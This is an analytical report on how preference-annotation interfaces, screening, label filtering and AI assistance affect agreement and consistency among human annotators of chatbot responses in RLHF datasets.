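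Whether ties are counted affects which figures in the large table can be compared. Stiennon and colleagues excluded indifferent responses, so their 72% is best compared with the 81% from MT-Bench. The 78% average among Jin and colleagues' three students includes ties, so it is best compared with MT-Bench's 63%. The 72% and 78% therefore don't show that the two groups were about equally consistent.

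Nvidia left out the tie option so that annotators would choose a side and look harder for small differences. Even so, 22% of the pairs in *HelpSteer2-Preference* were effectively ties, with an average preference that rounded to zero because annotators disagreed about which response was better. The researchers excluded these pairs from training. One of their examples has labels of −1, −1 and 1, so a majority vote would have produced a winner.

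### Screening annotators

Developers can also raise agreement before labelling starts by choosing annotators who agree with them. For InstructGPT, OpenAI compared applicants' labels with those of its researchers and used a soft cutoff of 75% agreement. Stiennon and colleagues kept annotators who passed a threshold for speed and agreement with the researchers, and later dismissed the lowest performers.

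Screening applicants by their agreement with researchers could raise inter-annotator agreement substantially without any change to the interface. Suppose half of the applicants pick the better response 90% of the time and the other half 70% of the time, while researchers do so 90% of the time. If errors are independent, the first group would agree with researchers on 82% of pairs and the second on 66%, so a 75% cutoff would admit only the first group. Two annotators drawn at random from all the applicants would agree on 68% of pairs on average, compared with 82% for two who passed the cutoff.

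The InstructGPT figures do not follow this pattern. A second group of annotators, who did not take the screening test and produced no training data, agreed with each other 77.3 ± 1.3% of the time, compared with 72.6 ± 1.5% for the screened group. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but the two groups may have judged different pairs. The screening test also assessed sensitivity to the preferences of different demographic groups and skill in spotting harmful outputs, which do not necessarily make annotators agree more often.

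Bai and colleagues chose not to screen crowdworkers by agreement. They identified about 20 prolific workers, who had produced around 80% of the data, and judged them mainly by the sophistication and variety of their conversations. They also let workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. These choices could easily have contributed to the 63% agreement with researchers, independently of the live chat interface.

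Whether screening annotators distorts a dataset depends on their role. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes annotators who extend the designers' own judgement to new cases, those who provide evidence about facts or public opinion, and those who have authority as representatives of the public. Stiennon and colleagues wanted summaries that were good by their own standards, so it made sense to select people who shared those standards. If annotators are supposed to represent the public, the same screening removes people with legitimate but different preferences. Coyne argues that inter-annotator agreement is then the wrong test of quality, because a representative group need not agree.

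### Removing disputed labels

Filtering after labelling had a larger measured effect. For each pair in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, the researchers kept the three labels closest to one another and removed the pair if those labels spanned more than two points. For example, labels of −3, −1, 2 and 3 reduce to −1, 2 and 3, which span four points, so the pair would be removed.

| Labels included | Weighted kappa |
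|---|---|
| All labels | 0.489 |
| Closest three labels, with disputed pairs removed | 0.843 |
| Pairs with an average of zero also removed | 0.878 |

The rule removed 10% of pairs, and dropping pairs with an average of zero removed 22% of the rest. The final kappa therefore covers about 70% of the original pairs, and for many of those it excludes the annotators who disagreed most. It describes the cleaned data fairly, but 0.489 is a better measure of how reliably people use the interface.

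This kind of rule can create agreement where none exists. If three annotators click at random on the six-point scale, their expected kappa is zero, but their labels will span two points or less on 28% of pairs. On those pairs alone, weighted kappa will be 0.76 or 0.83, depending on whether the step from −1 to 1 counts as one point or two. With five labels, the rule never removes a pair, because at least three of the five must be on the same side of the scale, and any three labels on one side are within two points of each other.

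Real annotators were not clicking at random, since their raw kappa was well above zero. But the filter also complicates other findings from the same data. Before comparing two responses, annotators rated the helpfulness of each from 0 to 4. When the ratings were equal, annotators still showed what the paper calls a consistent preference in 45.5% of cases. The researchers take this as evidence that comparisons detect differences that ratings miss. That may be right, but the filter can also make guesses look consistent. If four annotators guess at random between "slightly better" for one response and "slightly better" for the other, the closest three labels will be identical 62.5% of the time.

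Wang and colleagues used the same filter for their larger dataset and attribute their kappa of 0.890 partly to it, along with strict recruitment and quality control. They compare this with 0.878 for the earlier dataset, which they list as having 9,125 pairs. However, the earlier paper reports 0.878 only for the 7,118 pairs left after removing those with an average of zero. The 0.890 figure includes such pairs, so it is probably fairer to compare it with the earlier dataset's 0.843, which also includes them.

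Other developers filter comparisons by preference strength. Bai and colleagues discarded comparisons with the weakest preference rating. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a four-level scale, of which Meta used only the top two levels for training. This filtering has a reasonable basis, since *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) found that people also contradict their own "slightly better" labels fairly often. But more agreement does not guarantee a better reward model. Stiennon and colleagues found that low-confidence labels were less useful than high-confidence ones, but including them was still better than omitting them. Leaving out annotators with poorer agreement did not help either.

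### Differences between datasets with similar screens

Even if the datasets had been scored and filtered in the same way, they would not be a fair test of interfaces, because the tasks differ so much. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people compared two arguments for persuasiveness and agreed on only 56.0% of pairs, with an alpha of 0.118. Jin and colleagues' students also compared two texts at a time, but agreed on more than three-quarters of pairs. This is probably because Jin and colleagues deliberately selected dissimilar responses to each prompt, drawing them from 65 models, the largest with several hundred times as many parameters as the smallest. Readers can also reasonably disagree about which argument is more persuasive.

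Annotators can use the same scale in different ways. Wang and colleagues gave all annotators the same response options but hired them through two companies. Annotators from Scale AI labelled general, scientific and coding prompts, while those from Translated labelled multilingual prompts. Scale AI preferences clustered around "better" for one response or the other, and Translated preferences clustered around the middle of the scale. The researchers suggest that Scale AI may have trained its annotators to give stronger judgements, or that the multilingual prompts were easier and produced smaller differences between models.

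These habits affect weighted kappa because labels spread over the whole scale would differ more by chance. Kappa was 0.896 for general prompts, where preferences had a standard deviation of 2.04, and 0.857 for multilingual prompts, where it was 1.70. These figures imply an average squared disagreement of about 0.87 for general prompts and 0.83 for multilingual ones. Both estimates are approximate because the standard deviations describe averaged preferences, not individual labels. Still, they suggest that Translated's annotators were at least as close to each other in scale points, and that their kappa was lower because they gave more cautious answers.

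The same problems affect any comparison between rows of the large table. Wang and colleagues' kappa of 0.890 and the 0.52 for dementia-care dialogue come from different prompts, models and annotators. The first is a weighted measure on a six-point scale after filtering, and the second is an unweighted measure on three labels. Readers cannot tell from the published figures how much of the 0.37 gap, if any, the annotation interfaces caused.

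## Studies of highlighting, written reasons and assistance for annotators

Some interfaces require annotators to do extra work before they choose, such as marking passages or scoring each response. Others provide help from a search engine or a language model. To measure the effect of such a feature, researchers need to compare the same screen with and without it. Gooding and colleagues could not do this for their word highlighter because they introduced a new task at the same time. Later studies made this comparison more often, but they usually measured speed, accuracy or the quality of a trained model, and rarely whether annotators agreed more.

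### Marking passages and giving reasons

CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, had annotators mark what they liked and disliked in two responses before choosing between them. The responses were long answers by Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, to demanding questions about a document such as a news article or a restaurant review. The annotator worked through these steps:

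1. Read the question, skim the document and think about what a good answer would contain.
2. Read both responses, which appear side by side, and drag the cursor over passages to mark them green (liked) or red (disliked).
3. After each mark, tick reasons in a pop-up window, such as "It's too wordy", or write a different one.
4. Give reasons for liking or disliking each response as a whole.
5. Choose a response and explain the choice in writing.

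Annotators could choose a tie, but the instructions told them to do so "very, very rarely".

Four annotators used this interface to label the same 100 items. Fleiss' kappa for their choices was 0.47, with a margin of error of roughly ±0.11 given the number of items. If ties were rare and each side won about half the time, two annotators chose the same response on about 73.5% of items, close to the 72% that Stiennon and colleagues found for Reddit summaries. CH-Wang and colleagues give no agreement figure for choices made without marking, so the effect of marking on agreement is unknown.

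Agreement on the exact passages and reasons was negligible. CH-Wang and colleagues argue that this does not mean the annotators actively disagreed. Nobody had to mark every fault, and two people who marked the same sentence with slightly different boundaries would not match. They suspect that annotators would accept many of each other's marks as reasonable. Showing annotators someone else's marks and asking whether they agree would be a simple check.

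The researchers found that the full procedure took 455 seconds per pair, 9% longer than the 419 seconds for choosing without marks. They suggest that the difference is small because annotators have to read both responses carefully in either case. It might be larger for short responses, where reading takes up less of the total time.

They also tested whether the marks were useful for training. Llama rewrote the disliked passages one at a time, and each version formed a training pair with the one before it. Four people then compared answers from the trained models. Based on their ratings, the model trained on these rewrites would beat one trained on ordinary choices about 73% of the time, with a 95% interval from just over 50% to 81%. Reducing the number of rewrites to match the number of ordinary pairs made little difference. This supports collecting marks if a developer plans to use them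 for rewriting, but it does not show that marking improves people's choices, because the experiment varied the training data and not the screen on which people chose.

Song and colleagues' translation study is better evidence on agreement because it included side-by-side comparison both with and without error marking. Agreement was clearly higher with marking in only one of the two language pairs. However, Song and colleagues calculated the preferences from the marks, whereas CH-Wang and colleagues' annotators made a separate choice afterwards. Some of the gain could therefore come from using the same formula to weigh every annotator's marks.

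None of this evidence isolates the effect of written reasons. CH-Wang and colleagues had annotators give reasons and mark passages in the same procedure, and they ask whether the reasons were necessary. Explaining a choice might help annotators notice something they had overlooked, or it might just lead them to defend their first impression. Asking some annotators to write reasons before choosing, some after and some not at all would help distinguish these possibilities.

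### What gaze and mouse movements predict

Annotators' marks show only what they decide to report. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) recorded what people did while reading. Crowd workers held conversations with language models about topics of their choice. In the comparison task, they saw two models' responses side by side and said which they preferred. The website recorded the mouse position and used the worker's webcam to estimate where they were looking, about ten times a second.

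The researchers then tried to predict each worker's choice in 695 comparisons. A model trained on the text of the question and responses was right 55% of the time. A model that used gaze, mouse movements and the lengths of the texts was right 64% of the time. Accuracy was 63% without the gaze data and 61% without the mouse data. Workers tended to spend longer on the response they preferred and to read further into it.

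The 64% is probably a little high, because Chang and colleagues selected the 50 most useful measurements using all the data, including the comparisons they later used to test the predictions. Accuracy was 61% with every measurement included. Both figures are well below what a developer would need to replace the question with a recording.

Mouse movements were more informative for long responses, partly because workers had to move the mouse into the text box to scroll. For short responses, the model relied more on gaze. Workers also read the left response faster than the right and looked at different parts of the opening lines on each side, so a model trained on traces from one layout might do worse on another.

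In a further test, the researchers trained eight small language models on different sets of preference labels and had GPT-4.1-mini score their answers from 1 to 10. Labels predicted without the gaze data raised the average score by 0.35, compared with 0.12 for labels predicted from text and 0.11 for the workers' actual choices. This does not show that mouse movements are better evidence of a preference than asking the workers, because the actual choices came without a confidence score and so required a different training method. Adding gaze data also reduced the gain to 0.19, even though it had made the predictions more accurate.

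Chang and colleagues give no inter-annotator agreement figure for the recorded comparisons, in which workers asked their own questions. Workers did judge the same answers in a small check of two of the trained models, where the correlation between workers' overall scores was 0.35 for one model and 0.25 for the other. The traces predict what a particular person will choose, not whether a second person will agree. The changes of choice in Gooding and colleagues' pilot are more relevant to predicting agreement. Traces could also show whether annotators still read the responses when the screen offers them advice.

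### Scoring each response before comparing

*Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes an interface for judging answers from the search assistant on RedNote, a Chinese social media platform. Annotators see the user's query, the candidate answers, the posts the assistant retrieved and a model's analysis of what the user wanted. They first score each answer separately on basic requirements such as factual grounding, safety and format. Then they compare the answers side by side and rank them by overall quality.

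Scoring before choosing is sensible, since an annotator who has to check the facts in both answers is less likely to choose one for its style alone. But an annotator who has hastily given one answer a low score for format may then look for reasons to rank it lower overall. Annotators for *HelpSteer2-Preference* and participants in Broukhim and colleagues' study also rated responses before choosing, but neither study tested the effect of this order.

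Wu and colleagues do not report a version without the initial scores or a figure for agreement between annotators. Their automated scoring system, which they calibrated on human labels, ranked pairs of answers in the same order as human experts about 86% of the time, compared with 71% and 72% for two alternative systems. The systems differed in many other ways, so the result provides no evidence about the order of the annotators' tasks. A developer could test the order by randomly assigning half of the annotators to skip the initial scores.

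### Search engines and language models as assistants

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, gave annotators much more help. For each pair, language models first identified the type of task, whether it had an objective answer, how controversial it was and what a good response should do. They also wrote a guideline for judging that pair. Annotators could consult search engines and language models, and had to use a search engine when checking facts. For many objective pairs, a language model had already marked each response as correct or incorrect. Annotators were responsible for the final label and could not leave it entirely to a model.

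The researchers later relabelled pairs from this verified set in four ways and measured how often the new labels matched the verified ones. In the last method, the language model also saw similar pairs with their verified labels.

| Labelling method | Objective pairs | Subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Language models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without language-model tools | 81% | 76% |
| Language models with human curation | 87% | 77% |
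| The same, with retrieved examples | 93% | 84% |

These figures measure agreement with a reference made by the same project, not agreement between independent annotators. Two annotators who each match the reference 81% of the time could agree with each other on 62% to 100% of pairs, depending on how many mistakes they share. If their errors were independent and there were only two options, they would agree on 69%.

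The reference also favours the assisted methods. Annotators used language models to produce it, so it may contain some of the models' mistakes, and anyone working without those tools who avoided such a mistake would be marked wrong. The retrieved examples create a similar problem because they show the model how the project labelled comparable pairs. On subjective pairs, the examples may teach the model the project's taste as much as they improve its judgement. The project also discarded pairs when an annotator could not decide which response was better, so the table leaves out some of the hardest cases.

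People curating with language models beat unaided people by six percentage points on objective pairs but only one point on subjective pairs. The difference could arise because tools mainly help people check facts, calculations and code, or because the reference labels relied more heavily on language models for objective pairs.

A separate experiment avoids some of these problems by measuring reward models' performance on outside benchmarks. The same annotators reviewed three subsets of preference data, each with a different amount of help. The starting reward model averaged 71.0. Adding data reviewed without help raised it to 71.4, adding data reviewed with the model-written descriptions and guidelines raised it to 72.1, and adding data reviewed under the full protocol raised it to 74.2. Before the review, reward models trained on the three subsets had differed by up to 0.6 points, so the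 difference between the first two conditions could easily come from the data, but the gain from the full protocol is much larger.

This is the best evidence here that assistance can produce more useful labels, although it is not evidence about agreement. At least one benchmark used GPT-4's ratings to construct its pairs, which could favour reward models trained on labels that language models influenced. Other benchmarks have answers that can be checked independently, but Liu and colleagues report only the average across benchmarks for this experiment.

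### When the assistant is wrong

*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested the effect of incorrect advice on raters. It compared the accuracy of raters who worked alone with that of raters who received one of nine forms of help from an AI model. The help could include evidence, the model's reasoning, its judgement or its confidence.

When the model was wrong, showing its judgement with evidence and reasoning reduced the odds of a correct label by 54% compared with no assistance. If unaided raters got 70% of such items right, this would lower their accuracy to 52%. Showing confidence as well reduced the odds by 47%, and showing only judgement and confidence reduced them by 30%. The other forms of help, including a judgement alone, had no statistically significant effect. But the largest reduction among them was 29%, almost the same as the significant 30%, so a judgement alone may still be harmful.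 The larger reductions with evidence and reasoning suggest that a persuasive explanation can make bad advice harder to reject.

Annotators who receive the same advice may agree more because they all follow it. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) includes a small example from outside preference labelling. Four people who rated a conference paper using the same AI-written critique gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The average gap between two ratings was 0.5 points with the shared critique and 2.5 points in the original reviews. With only one paper, the difference could be chance, but the researchers also raise the possibility that such critiques anchor people's judgements.

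A hint can have this effect without stating a preference. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their guidelines make labels more consistent but may fail to capture minority preferences. In *DxHF* (2025), a language model splits each response into short claims, and the interface fades the less relevant ones. *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment* (2026) explains that annotators can reorder the claims, select a keyword to find related claims in both responses, or return to the full text. These tools could make long responses much easier to compare, but if the interface wrongly fades an important claim, every annotator may overlook it.

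The DxHF study tested its interface with 160 people and used labels from Anthropic's preference data as the correct answers, so it measured accuracy against earlier labels rather than agreement between participants. Those labels are also a weak standard, since Anthropic's own researchers agreed with a sample of them only about 63% of the time. An annotator who used the interface to spot a false claim that the original worker had missed, and so chose the other response, would be marked wrong.

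The same example shows why greater agreement under assistance is not necessarily a bad sign. Suppose annotators comparing the two answers about the South African president see a note that Jacob Zuma has left office. More of them will probably correctly choose the answer that does not name him as president. Without the note, some of their disagreement would have come from not knowing this fact.

Researchers could test whether annotators check hints or just follow them by making some hints wrong. They would need pairs in which experts had confirmed the errors without using the assistant. They could randomly give each annotator no hint, a hint about a real error or a plausible hint about an error that does not exist. If annotators check the hints, accurate ones should improve their labels and false ones should do little damage. If they just follow them, false hints should produce high agreement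 on the wrong response.

This test requires a correct answer, which many preference pairs lack. For those pairs, researchers could have two assistants each write a critique, show each annotator one of them, and measure how often annotators agree. Much higher agreement between annotators who saw the same critique than between those who saw different ones would suggest that the choice depends on the critique. Some difference would be reasonable, because the critiques might identify different real faults. Researchers could then show everyone both critiques and ask them to choose again, to see how much of the difference remained.

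Wu and colleagues use a simpler check in their search project. One group of annotators scores answers without seeing the automated system's reasoning, and another sees both the reasoning and the evidence it cites. Senior experts review the cases in which the groups' scores differ. This can catch both cases where the system misled annotators and errors that only the assisted group noticed. Wu and colleagues do not report how often each happened, and the check would miss any mistake that both groups made.

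## Repeated judgements and the causes of disagreement

Two annotators with identical tastes would still disagree sometimes, because people do not always make the same choice twice. Showing the same annotator the same comparison more than once measures this inconsistency. The rest of the disagreement comes from lasting differences between annotators, such as whether they prefer short answers. A clearer interface might make each annotator more consistent, but removing lasting differences usually means telling annotators what to prefer.

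### The same comparison three days later

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* includes a small test-retest study. Participants compared pairs of chatbot answers to questions from their own ChatGPT history. One answer in each pair drew on personal information about them. They rated the strength of their preference on a five-point scale with "about the same" in the middle. Ten of them returned after three days and judged the same pairs again, without seeing their earlier choices.

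They preferred the same response in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68.0%. The rate was 73.9% (34 of 46) when they had first called a response much better and 58.6% (17 of 29) when they had called it slightly better. The margin of error is at least ±11 points for the overall rate and about ±22 points for the gap between strong and slight preferences. The study is too small to establish that strong preferences last longer, though it makes sense that they would.

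All 75 pairs had a winner the first time, so a participant who later chose "about the same" counted as having changed their mind. The paper does not separate these cases from reversals. If half of the 24 changes were ties, people who picked a winner both times would have picked the same one 81% of the time. The paper does not report whether each response stayed on the same side of the screen. Favouring one side would make people look more consistent if the positions stayed the same, and less consistent if they switched.

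Each participant judged answers to their own questions, so the study has no figure for agreement between people. The two kinds of agreement are related, though. Suppose that one annotator would choose response A with probability p and another would choose it with probability q, and that all their choices are independent. Then, over many pairs,

average test-retest agreement − inter-annotator agreement = average of (p − q)².

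The right-hand side cannot be negative, so on average people cannot agree with each other more often than they agree with themselves. If a team measured 80% test-retest agreement and 72% inter-annotator agreement on the same pairs and screen, inconsistency would account for 20 of the 28 points of disagreement and lasting differences for the other 8. The same calculation cannot be done with the 68% here and the 72% for Reddit summaries, because the tasks, people and treatment of ties differed. People who remember their earlier answers will seem more consistent than they are.

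A reward model can predict people's choices more accurately than people repeat them, so test-retest agreement is not an upper limit on its accuracy. The paper compares its model's accuracy of 72.8% on strong preferences with participants' own consistency of 73.9%. But a model that predicts each person's usual choice does not need to reproduce their slips. If every pair were equally difficult, 73.9% consistency would mean that people made their usual choice 85% of the time, so a model that always predicted that choice would be 85% accurate. The limit would be as low as 74% only if people always made the same choice on some pairs and chose at random on the rest.

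### Inconsistent ratings in two datasets

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many RLHF labels do not reflect genuine preferences. They compared the ratings that one person gave to two very similar items, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the ratings differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. In PRISM, where people rated chatbot responses, 136 of 683 pairs were inconsistent (19.9%). In PluriHarms, where 100 people rated how harmful prompts were, 240 of 673 pairs were inconsistent (35.7%).

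Both counts include differences that are not inconsistencies. Of the 136 pairs from PRISM, 135 had identical prompts but only 65 had identical responses, so in about half of the cases people gave different scores to different texts. In PluriHarms, four of the seven prompt pairs differed in ways that should affect a harm rating. For example, one prompt asked how a school records grades, and the other asked what personal details it keeps about its pupils. In about 106 of the 240 cases, the annotator gave the more harmful prompt a clearly higher score, which is consistent under the definition in the paper's appendix. (The main text defines the categories differently, but only the appendix's definition gives a total close to 240.) Not counting these cases reduces the rate from 36% to about 20%.

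Ghafouri and colleagues also report that the median PRISM annotator was inconsistent on 56.4% of similar pairs, almost three times the pooled rate of 19.9%. The two figures seem to come from different sets of pairs, although a few very consistent annotators supplying most of the pairs could also produce this gap. An appendix lists 43,933 similar pairs from PRISM, 54.9% of them inconsistent, and the median fits this larger set. The appendix also says that, in earlier drafts, only 26.55% of PRISM annotators had any inconsistent pair. If that figure refers to the 683 pairs, the median annotator's inconsistency rate on those pairs is zero.

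The larger set probably contains many different responses to the same prompt. Its inconsistency rate stays between 54% and 55% whether the prompts are loosely similar or identical, as expected if the scores mainly reflected differences between responses. The 56.4% figure is therefore poor evidence that the typical annotator contradicts themselves more than half the time.

The clearest evidence of inconsistency comes from the three PluriHarms pairs that the researchers judged to be equivalent requests in different words. An annotator's two scores for a pair differed by more than 30 points in 47 of 281 cases (16.7%). The rate was 5% for two harmless questions about the education of bank executives, 22% for two questions about finding weaknesses in software, and 24% for two requests to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems, which one annotator scored 100 and 0.

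The average scores suggest that these inconsistencies have different causes. For the software questions, the averages were 48 and 49, so people's scores moved in both directions and cancelled out. For the reactor requests, the averages were 80 and 65, so one wording generally seemed more dangerous, perhaps because it mentioned ignoring alarms. A single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and some annotators may have seen a real difference between the reactor requests. But if only the wording differed, a group that saw just one version could agree closely on a score and would still have scored the other version differently.

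### Four types of response

Ghafouri and colleagues divide annotators' responses into four types. A non-attitude is an answer from an annotator who has no opinion but has to enter something. A constructed preference is one the annotator forms on the spot from whatever seems important. A measurement artifact results from a problem with the task, such as confusion about the scale or careless reading. A genuine preference reflects the annotator's actual values or tastes, though it may not be fully settled.

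They applied this scheme to 44 PRISM cases in which one person gave different scores to the same response from the same model.

| Type | Cases | Example | Scores | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | A standard reply to "Hello" | 10, 50, 100 | Exclude or give less weight |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
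| Measurement artifact | 4 | A reply that only repeats the prompt | 47, 1 | Fix the task or screen annotators |
| Genuine preference | 1 | A reply agreeing with a user's view of people who lead insurrections | 63, 85 | Use for training |

These numbers do not show how common each type is in RLHF data, because the researchers selected the cases for being inconsistent, which excludes most genuine preferences. All 18 cases involving greetings and similar exchanges were non-attitudes. The researchers treat this as support for the scheme, but it largely follows from their definition, since they classified a case as a non-attitude partly because its content gave no plausible basis for a preference. The cases had to match in prompt, response and model, but not in the earlier conversation, and a person might reasonably score "You're welcome" differently after good advice than after bad advice.

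Both datasets also consist of ratings rather than pairwise choices. Pairwise labels avoid the drift in standards that affects separate scores, so they may be more consistent than these ratings. But an annotator with no preference between two greetings must still choose one if the interface has no tie option.

Ghafouri and colleagues recommend adding an "unsure" option to the screen, asking only whether a routine greeting is acceptable, and asking about accuracy and completeness separately instead of overall quality. They did not test whether any of these changes makes people more consistent.

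### Objections to the argument

Inattention may explain some of the inconsistency. Ghafouri and colleagues argue against this explanation because inconsistency persists among people who passed attention checks, and because it varies with wording and content. However, they do not give separate figures for the people who passed, and somebody clicking without reading could easily give the same greeting scores of 10, 50 and 100. Inattention probably also varies with content, because people have less reason to concentrate on a greeting. It would not easily explain the 15-point average gap between the two reactor requests.

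Another objection is that statisticians can already model noisy annotators, for example by giving each one a separate error rate. The researchers respond that the same noise model should not be used for non-attitudes and constructed preferences, because only constructed preferences contain any information about values. They also argue that inconsistency is not neutral noise. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average than the less consistent half.

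That argument depends on an unusual measure of inconsistency, which divides the variation in a person's ratings within a theme, such as privacy, by the variation in random sets of the same person's ratings. Someone who separates mild requests from severe ones within a theme will score as more inconsistent, even if they would repeat every rating exactly. The 13-point gap may therefore be partly a difference between people who condemn a whole topic and people who distinguish between requests.

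Ghafouri and colleagues argue that averaging over a large dataset does not remove errors that lean in one direction. They report that excluding the more inconsistent annotators changes the majority harm label on 18.6% of prompts. In the simulation behind this claim, which drew five annotators at a time, using only the consistent half changed 17 labels from those of the full panel, and using only the inconsistent half changed 11. The researchers acknowledge that they have not shown whether filtering annotators improves a reward model, and that nobody knows how common the problem is in other datasets.

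They also answer the objection that repeated labels cost too much. Repeating 5% of a 10,000-label project adds 500 labels, or $250 at 50 cents each. They recommend 15 to 20 repeats per annotator, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat. Even 20 repeats are too few to assess one person precisely, since a consistency rate of 70% would have a margin of about ±20 points. But 500 repeats would give a useful figure for the whole project, with a margin of about ±4 points.

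### Reasons for disagreement between annotators

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined disagreements between annotators in two datasets of chatbot responses. In MultiPref, four annotators compared each pair and could choose a tie. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators scored each response from 1 to 5, and the researchers derived preferences from the scores. Weighted kappa was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. When the items are the same, choosing between responses directly usually produces slightly more agreement than scoring them separately, so the higher agreement in HelpSteer2 probably reflects other differences between the datasets.

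The researchers then selected pairs on which annotators preferred different responses, leaving out pairs with only ties and slight preferences. The selected pairs made up 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2. The researchers read samples of these pairs and identified ten causes of disagreement, several of which could apply to a single pair. The table gives their estimates, with the four causes that involve refusals combined in one row. The last column adds an assessment of what an interface could do about each cause.

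| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 | What an interface could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% | Help annotators find and check them |
| Ambiguous prompt | 20% | 22% | Say which reading to use, or let annotators report the ambiguity |
| Length | 38% | 44% | State a target length |
| Format | 20% | 32% | State a preferred style |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% | Describe the intended reader |
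| Refusals | 4–20% for each cause | 0–4% for each cause | State when and how the model should refuse |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% | Very little |

Errors are the only cause of disagreement in the table that an interface could address without someone first deciding what a good response looks like. For example, a search box can help annotators find a wrong date. For length, format, technical level and refusals, the interface can only show annotators which policy to apply. They may then agree more, but an annotator who dislikes long answers will still dislike them. Instructions on how to read an ambiguous prompt would also settle the disagreement, but the user may have meant something else. No instruction is likely to make people agree on which of two comic poems is better.

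Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual tastes rather than annotators' mistakes. Their evidence does not fully support this, because no annotator repeated a comparison. An annotator who chose the shorter response one day might have chosen the longer one on another, and Ghafouri and colleagues would call that a constructed preference. To show a lasting taste for shorter responses, researchers would need to find the same person choosing them across many pairs or on several occasions.

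The list of causes also has no category for the interface. If two people each chose the response on the left but saw the responses in opposite orders, they would disagree, and a researcher reading the texts afterwards would probably attribute the disagreement to length or format, since almost any two responses differ in both. When three of the researchers classified the same disagreements, their kappas were only 0.59 and 0.58. The percentages are a useful guide to what people might reasonably disagree about, but they do not measure how much disagreement a better interface would remove.

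### How agreement can rise while accuracy falls

An interface can also increase agreement by pushing annotators towards the same mistakes. Suppose two annotators agree on 72% of pairs and each chooses the better response 83% of the time, as in the simple model with independent errors. Now suppose a new layout makes both choose the left-hand response on the same random 20% of pairs, regardless of its content. The better response is on the left half the time.

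On the affected pairs, each annotator is right 50% of the time, so overall accuracy is 0.8 × 83% + 0.2 × 50%, or about 77%. If both annotators see the responses in the same order, they always agree on the affected pairs, and overall agreement is 0.8 × 72% + 0.2 × 100%, or about 78%. If the software randomises the order separately for each annotator, they agree on half of the affected pairs, and overall agreement is about 68%.

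| Condition | Accuracy | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Original layout | 83% | 72% |
| New layout, same order for both annotators | 77% | 78% |
| New layout, order randomised separately | 77% | 68% |

The labels in the last two rows are equally accurate, although agreement differs by ten points. A team that showed every annotator the responses in the same order would think that the new layout had improved its data. If repeated pairs kept their original order, the team might also find that individual annotators had become more consistent.

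Position would do less harm if it affected only the choices that annotators would otherwise have guessed. Accuracy would not change, because a guess and a choice based on position are equally likely to be right. Agreement would still rise from 72% to 82% if annotators saw the responses in the same order, and would stay at 72% if the order were randomised separately for each annotator.

A developer can detect the effect by comparing how often annotators agree when they see a pair in the same order and when they see it in opposite orders. In the first example, agreement would be 78% for the same order and 58% for opposite orders. This 20-point gap equals the share of pairs that position decides, and it would be the same if position affected only guesses. Order seems to affect human annotators much less in practice. If position decided 5% of pairs, accuracy would fall by less than two points,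 and a team would need more than 600 pairs in each group to distinguish the gap from chance.

Position bias is the easy case because software can reorder the responses without changing them. Suppose instead that a layout makes both annotators choose the longer response on 20% of pairs, and that the longer response is better in half of those pairs. Agreement again rises to 78% and accuracy falls to 77%, but randomising the order makes no difference because length is a property of the response. A reward model can also learn to prefer longer responses, but it can't learn to prefer those on the left because it isn't given their screen position. Zhang and colleagues found that people often disagree about length, so real annotators do not all share this bias. But a layout that made long answers look thorough could make annotators agree more often because of how the responses are displayed rather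 than how good they are.

### When disagreement is an error

Whether a developer should try to remove lasting differences depends on which of Coyne's three roles the annotators have: extending the designers' judgement, providing evidence or exercising authority. If annotators disagree about a fact, such as the correct dose of a medicine, somebody is wrong. If they disagree about how well a response follows the designers' policy, either somebody is wrong or the policy is unclear. Coyne considers inter-annotator agreement a suitable check in these cases because everyone is trying to meet the same standard. However, annotators can also agree because they share a habit, so a developer should compare some labels with the designers' own answers or with verified facts, supplied by people who did not see the same misleading screen.

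If annotators are reporting what a community finds offensive, a 60–40 split may be an accurate measurement of that community. Coyne recommends keeping the percentage in such cases rather than only the majority view. For politically controversial questions, such as whether a chatbot should say who won the 2020 US election, Coyne suggests giving a representative group the authority to decide. The developer then needs a fair way to settle disagreements within the group. An interface that nudged members towards consensus would interfere with the group's decision.

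Standard reward models tend to lose this information. Zhang and colleagues found that these models favour one response about as decisively when annotators disagree as when they agree. The researchers also trained models that predict a range of possible rewards for each response, which distinguished disputed pairs from agreed ones better, improving by 0.16 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

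The elicitation question can tell annotators which role they have. Coyne's examples include "Which best fits company policy?" for designers' preferences and "Do you think that most people would find this offensive?" for community views. Many real instructions are much vaguer. OpenAI told its InstructGPT annotators to ensure outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", without saying whose idea of harm to use. Coyne suggests that such vagueness may partly explain low agreement, because some annotators apply the company's standards and others their own. The idea is plausible but untested, since the experiments on question wording did not measure agreement between annotators.

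The same disagreement can therefore be an error in one project and useful information in another. Suppose annotators split evenly between a 50-word answer and a 350-word answer to a question about jewellery. Coyne regards style as largely the designers' decision, so a company that wants short answers can add an on-screen instruction saying so and treat choosing the long one as a mistake. A company that wants to know what its users like should leave that instruction out and record the split. It could then repeat some comparisons a few days later. If most people make the same choice again, the company has found two groups of users with different tastes. If they switch at random, the split mostly reflects indifference.

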